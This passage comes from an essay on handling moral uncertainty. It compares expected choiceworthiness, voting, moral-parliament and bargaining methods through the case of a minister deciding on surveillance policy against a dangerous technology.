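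One could represent an absolute prohibition with an infinitely negative score. But infinity multiplied by any credence above zero is still infinity, so a one-in-a-million credence in the absolute right would rule out universal surveillance even if the minister were almost certain that no such right existed. If she also had a tiny credence in a religion on which the Panopticon would save souls from endless torment, she would have infinities on both sides and no way to compare them.

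Normalisation keeps the prohibition finite, but it distorts the rest of the view. If the rights-based scores were −990 for universal surveillance, 6 for the status quo and 10 for targeted measures, rescaling them to run from 0 to 10 would give 0, 9.96 and 10. Someone with this view might care a good deal whether the state protects people by legitimate means, but the rescaled scores make her seem almost indifferent between the status quo and targeted measures.

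MacAskill and colleagues respond by matching the method to the information each theory provides. Some theories measure how much better one option is than another, while others only rank the options. For theories that only rank, MacAskill has proposed a voting rule called the Borda count. In a simple version, each policy earns a point for every policy it beats under a theory, weighted by credence in that theory. Targeted measures earn 1.6 points, universal surveillance 0.95 and the status quo 0.45. This is a sensible way to include theories without numbers, but it ignores how much worse one policy is than another, and taking that into account was the reason for preferring expected choiceworthiness to a head count.

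### Delegates in an imaginary parliament

Bostrom suggested a different approach in 2006 and later developed it with Ord. A person imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates bargain, then vote, and she does what they decide. The minister's parliament has 40 total utilitarians, 15 delegates who give priority to reducing suffering, 30 defenders of rights and 15 who are averse to risk.

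The result depends on the voting rules. Under ordinary majority voting, a party representing a theory with 51 per cent credence would win every vote and could ignore the others. Newberry and Ord prefer "proportional chances voting", in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. A small party then always has some chance of winning, so larger parties have a reason to offer it concessions.

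If the minister's delegates make no deal, there is a 40 per cent chance of universal surveillance and a 60 per cent chance of targeted measures. The total utilitarians value that gamble at 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 8 = 8.8, so they won't accept the targeted measures unchanged, which they score at 8. The gamble is worth 6 to the defenders of rights and to those who put suffering first, and 7.6 to the risk-averse if they also weight the scores by probability. Everyone would therefore gain from a stricter version of the targeted measures that scored 9 with the total utilitarians, 7 with the defenders of rights and those who put suffering first, and 8 with the risk-averse.

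That compromise has an expected choiceworthiness of only 7.95, so a minister who added up scores would still prefer the original targeted measures, which score 9.2. The threat of a lottery gives the total utilitarians bargaining power that they lack when she adds up scores.

Holding the lottery might impose a policy that hardly any delegates support, so Newberry and Ord have the delegates negotiate as if a lottery would decide, then choose the option with the most votes. This works because the delegates are imaginary and we can assume they believe in the lottery, whereas real politicians would see through the trick. If the minister's delegates reach no deal, targeted measures win by 60 votes to 40.

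Newberry and Ord think that their method reflects how people feel about compromise better than maximising expected choiceworthiness does. Suppose someone has credence in two theories. One policy scores 10 on the first theory and 1 on the second, a rival policy scores 1 and 10, and a compromise scores 5 on both. If she has equal credence in the theories, each extreme policy has an expected score of 5.5 and the compromise has 5. If she moves credence towards either theory, the policy that scores higher on that theory does better still. The compromise never wins, however she divides her credence and whatever the relative stakes. Delegates in a parliament could agree on it, but only if each side expected less than 5 from the vote. With equal numbers and these scores, each side would expect 5.5 and reject it, but they would accept a compromise that scored 6 on both.

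### Bargaining from a starting point

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt drop the voting and model moral theories as parties to a negotiation. Economists usually predict the outcome of a negotiation with a formula by the mathematician John Nash. The predicted outcome is the option with the largest product of the parties' gains over the "disagreement point", which is what happens if the talks fail. For example, gains of 4 and 4 (a product of 16) beat gains of 2 and 6 (a product of 12), so the formula favours even divisions.

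To take account of credence, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise each theory's gain to the power of the credence in it. If the minister treats the status quo as the disagreement point, targeted measures bring gains of 8, 5, 4 and 10 on her four views. The product is

8⁰·⁴ × 5⁰·¹⁵ × 4⁰·³ × 10⁰·¹⁵ ≈ 6.3.

Universal surveillance is not a candidate, because it is worse than the status quo on two of the views, and no party accepts a deal that leaves it worse off than no deal. The minister therefore chooses targeted measures.

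The total utilitarian's protest about stakes doesn't change the formula's ranking of the options, because multiplying his scores by 12,500 multiplies every product by the same number. Nobody needs to know whether a point on his scale is worth more than a point on the rights defender's, just as two people can agree on a price for a car without comparing how happy the deal will make them. Kaczmarek and colleagues count this among the main attractions of bargaining, along with its resistance to fanaticism.

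### Taking away the popular option

Nearly every method leads to targeted measures in the minister's case because those measures score at least 8 on every view. If they were unavailable, she would have to choose between universal surveillance and the status quo. This could happen if the dangerous technology needed only household materials, leaving nothing specific to control.

| Method | All three policies available | Targeted measures unavailable |
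|---|---|---|
| Favourite theory | universal surveillance | universal surveillance |
| Favourite option | targeted measures, 60% to 40% | universal surveillance, 55% to 45% |
| Expected choiceworthiness | targeted measures, 9.2 to 4.6 | universal surveillance, 4.6 to 2.55 |
| Parliament, if nobody makes a deal | targeted measures, 60 votes to 40 | universal surveillance, 55 votes to 45 |
| Bargaining from the status quo | targeted measures | status quo |

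If she adds up scores, she now chooses to build the Panopticon, but by a narrow margin. Normalising the scores again for two policies makes them 5.5 and 4.5, and on the original scores, raising the stakes of the rights-based view by a factor of about 2.1 reverses the result. The parliament's majority is also fragile, because the 15 risk-averse delegates don't much like universal surveillance. If defenders of rights won over six of them with a concession on another issue, the status quo would win by 51 votes to 49.

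Bargaining leads her to keep the status quo, because universal surveillance makes things worse on the suffering-focused and rights-based views. A single dissenting view would be enough to produce this result, however attractive such caution about a drastic policy may seem. If she were 99 per cent confident in total utilitarianism and 1 per cent confident in the rights-based view, she would still keep the status quo. Critics of expected choiceworthiness recommend bargaining as a cure for fanaticism, but here it would let a view she thinks very improbable block the policy.

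Bargaining also favours small improvements that everyone accepts over large ones that some oppose. Suppose a weak set of measures scored 3 with the total utilitarian, 5.5 with the suffering-focused, 6.5 with the defender of rights and 2 with the risk-averse. Each score is higher than the status quo's, so the bargainers would accept the measures. But a minister who maximised expected choiceworthiness would choose universal surveillance, which scores 4.6 compared with about 4.3 for the weak measures.

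### Why the starting point matters

The veto comes from assuming that the status quo continues if the theories fail to agree. This is often true in a real legislature, where the law stays as it is until somebody changes it. But moral theories inside one person's head are not really negotiating. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt concede that there is no obvious fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree, and consider several other starting points for the bargaining.

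Each view could instead start from the worst score that any available policy has on it. With all three policies available, every view starts from 0 and the minister still chooses targeted measures. If only two are available, the formula leads to a lottery with a 55 per cent chance of universal surveillance, equal to her combined credence in the two views that prefer it.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a reason for leaving out any policy that another policy beats on every view, which is that adding a hopeless proposal could otherwise change the outcome. Targeted measures beat the status quo on every view, so the status quo would be left out. The total utilitarian then starts from 8, the risk-averse from 4, and the other two from 0. From there, the total utilitarian gains only if universal surveillance becomes more likely, and the others gain only if targeted measures do. The product is largest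 when the chance of each policy equals the credence in the views that favour it, so the minister should hold a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of universal surveillance. With the status quo included, all four accepted targeted measures, so the result depends on an apparently technical choice about where the negotiations start.

Kaczmarek and colleagues model moral theories as traders in a market, each of which owns a share of a person's resources in proportion to her credence in it. They designed the model for people deciding how to spend money. Someone torn between two charities splits her donation, unless another arrangement is better according to both theories. In one of their examples, a woman is torn between a view on which creating happy people is good and a view on which creating anybody is bad. If she gives half her money to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity,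 the effects cancel out. Protecting children from malaria is worthwhile on both views, so giving all her money to that is better on both than splitting it.

A donor who is torn about surveillance could make the same mistake. If she spent half her money lobbying for universal surveillance and half lobbying against it, she might achieve nothing. Funding the screening of DNA orders would be better on both views.

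However, a government usually cannot build 40 per cent of a universal surveillance system. For choices like this, Kaczmarek and colleagues use a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding equals the credence in it. Representatives of the theories can make deals before the draw. The minister's total utilitarian would again refuse a deal worth 8 to him, because his lottery ticket is worth 8.8. Without a deal, universal surveillance has a 40 per cent chance of being chosen, or 55 per cent if targeted measures are unavailable.

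The three philosophers disagree about whether a person should let chance decide such things. They discuss a case in which someone has 10 per cent credence in a theory on which he should push a stranger in front of a runaway trolley to save two others, and 90 per cent in one that forbids it. One of the three finds it plausible that he should push with a probability of 10 per cent, and another finds this "wildly unattractive". They therefore offer a second version, in which he does whatever the lottery makes most likely. The minister would then choose targeted measures if she could, and universal surveillance if she couldn't. So two respectable kinds of bargaining give different answers to the harder choice, only because their starting points differ.

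Lotteries cause trouble for the risk-averse view too. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that every theory values a gamble by multiplying scores by probabilities, and say they do not know how to adapt bargaining to theories that don't. They note that maximising expected choiceworthiness has the same limitation. On Buchak's theory with *n* = 2, the 40 per cent gamble on universal surveillance is worth 4 + 0.6² × 6 = 6.16 to the risk-averse view, not its expected score of 7.6. If attitudes to risk count as rival moral theories, it is hard to say what the theories are bargaining over.

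### Deciding issues together or apart

The outcome of bargaining can also depend on how many decisions the minister takes at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show this with the example of a woman who must choose whether to kill one person to save two, and also whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. The same could happen to a minister who is evenly divided between total utilitarianism and a rights-based view and must decide on both universal monitoring and preventive detention. Suppose the scores, again invented, are as follows:

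| Policy | Total utilitarian | Rights-based |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and detention | 10 | −10 |
| Monitoring without detention | 9 | 9 |
| Detention without monitoring | −9 | −9 |
| Neither | −10 | 10 |

The total utilitarian cares far more about monitoring than detention, while the defender of rights cares far more about preventing detention than preventing monitoring. If the minister considers the four combinations together and bargaining starts from each view's worst outcome, the result is monitoring without detention, which is almost ideal for both. If she takes the two questions one at a time, bargaining leads her to toss a coin over each, with a 25 per cent chance of detention without monitoring, which is nearly the worst outcome on both views.

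Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a serious defect, because nobody can plan a whole life in a single decision, and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary. Newberry and Ord find a similar dilemma in the parliament. If delegates vote on each decision separately, they can end up with a series of decisions that they all like less than some other series, but a single vote on everything is too complicated to hold.

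Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the grouping need not be arbitrary, because a person should consider together all the plans she can decide on now. A cabinet can easily decide about monitoring and detention at the same meeting, so it should, and the good compromise follows. But no cabinet can settle today how its successors will run a surveillance system a century from now. That is awkward because a total utilitarian delegate would give up a great deal for a promise about the distant future, and nobody today can keep such a promise.

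In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. One reason was the problem of grouping, and another was that bargaining can treat a coin toss between two extremes as equivalent to a true compromise. People who like to divide their donations between two causes would usually be less happy to toss a coin and give everything to one of them. Similarly, someone who wants a moderate surveillance policy does not want an even chance of the Panopticon instead. By the time they published the paper in 2024, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had come to think it an open question which method is better.

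### Should moral doubt affect the choice at all?

Some philosophers reject all these methods because they think that, even if ignorance of facts can change what a person should do, ignorance about morality cannot. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt cite Elizabeth Harman, Brian Weatherson and Brian Hedden as defenders of this view. Someone who packs a raincoat for a day that turns out dry has made a reasonable decision, because she could not know the weather. But if an official is 95 per cent confident that a minority's interests count for nothing, his confidence doesn't make it right to treat its members accordingly. In the same way, if the rights-based view is correct, a minister who builds universal surveillance wrongs billions of people, and a calculation that came out at 4.6 against 2.55 does not excuse her.

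The example of the official is powerful, but it may show only that his confidence was unjustified. MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether a method should use the credences people have or those they ought to have given their evidence. If it should use the credences they ought to have, the official's prejudice does not excuse him. The minister's doubts are better justified, because thoughtful people have argued about total utilitarianism and rights for centuries without settling the question.

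Another objection to hedging between moral theories is that a good person cares about other people's privacy, suffering and survival, while someone who hedges seems to care about having a clean moral record. This is a fair criticism of some people who hedge. But a minister who cares about these things for their own sake might hedge out of that concern, because she is unsure how much each of them matters.

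Defenders of the methods usually reply that "should" has more than one sense. MacAskill and colleagues call an option "appropriate" if a rational and morally conscientious person with the same beliefs would not prefer any other. The appropriate option can differ from the one that is right according to the true theory. Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrate the difference with a well-known puzzle about uncertainty over facts. A hundred miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and a rescuer doesn't know which. If she blocks the right shaft, everybody is saved. If she blocks the wrong one, everybody drowns, and if she does nothing, ten die. She should do nothing, even though she knows this is not the best option.

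Targeted measures look like the rescuer's safe choice if the minister's doubt about total utilitarianism is like the rescuer's doubt about which shaft the miners are in. Philosophers who deny this likeness say that she should build universal surveillance if total utilitarianism is true and should not if it is false. They may be right in that sense of "should", but she still has to decide whether to sign the order without knowing which theory is true.
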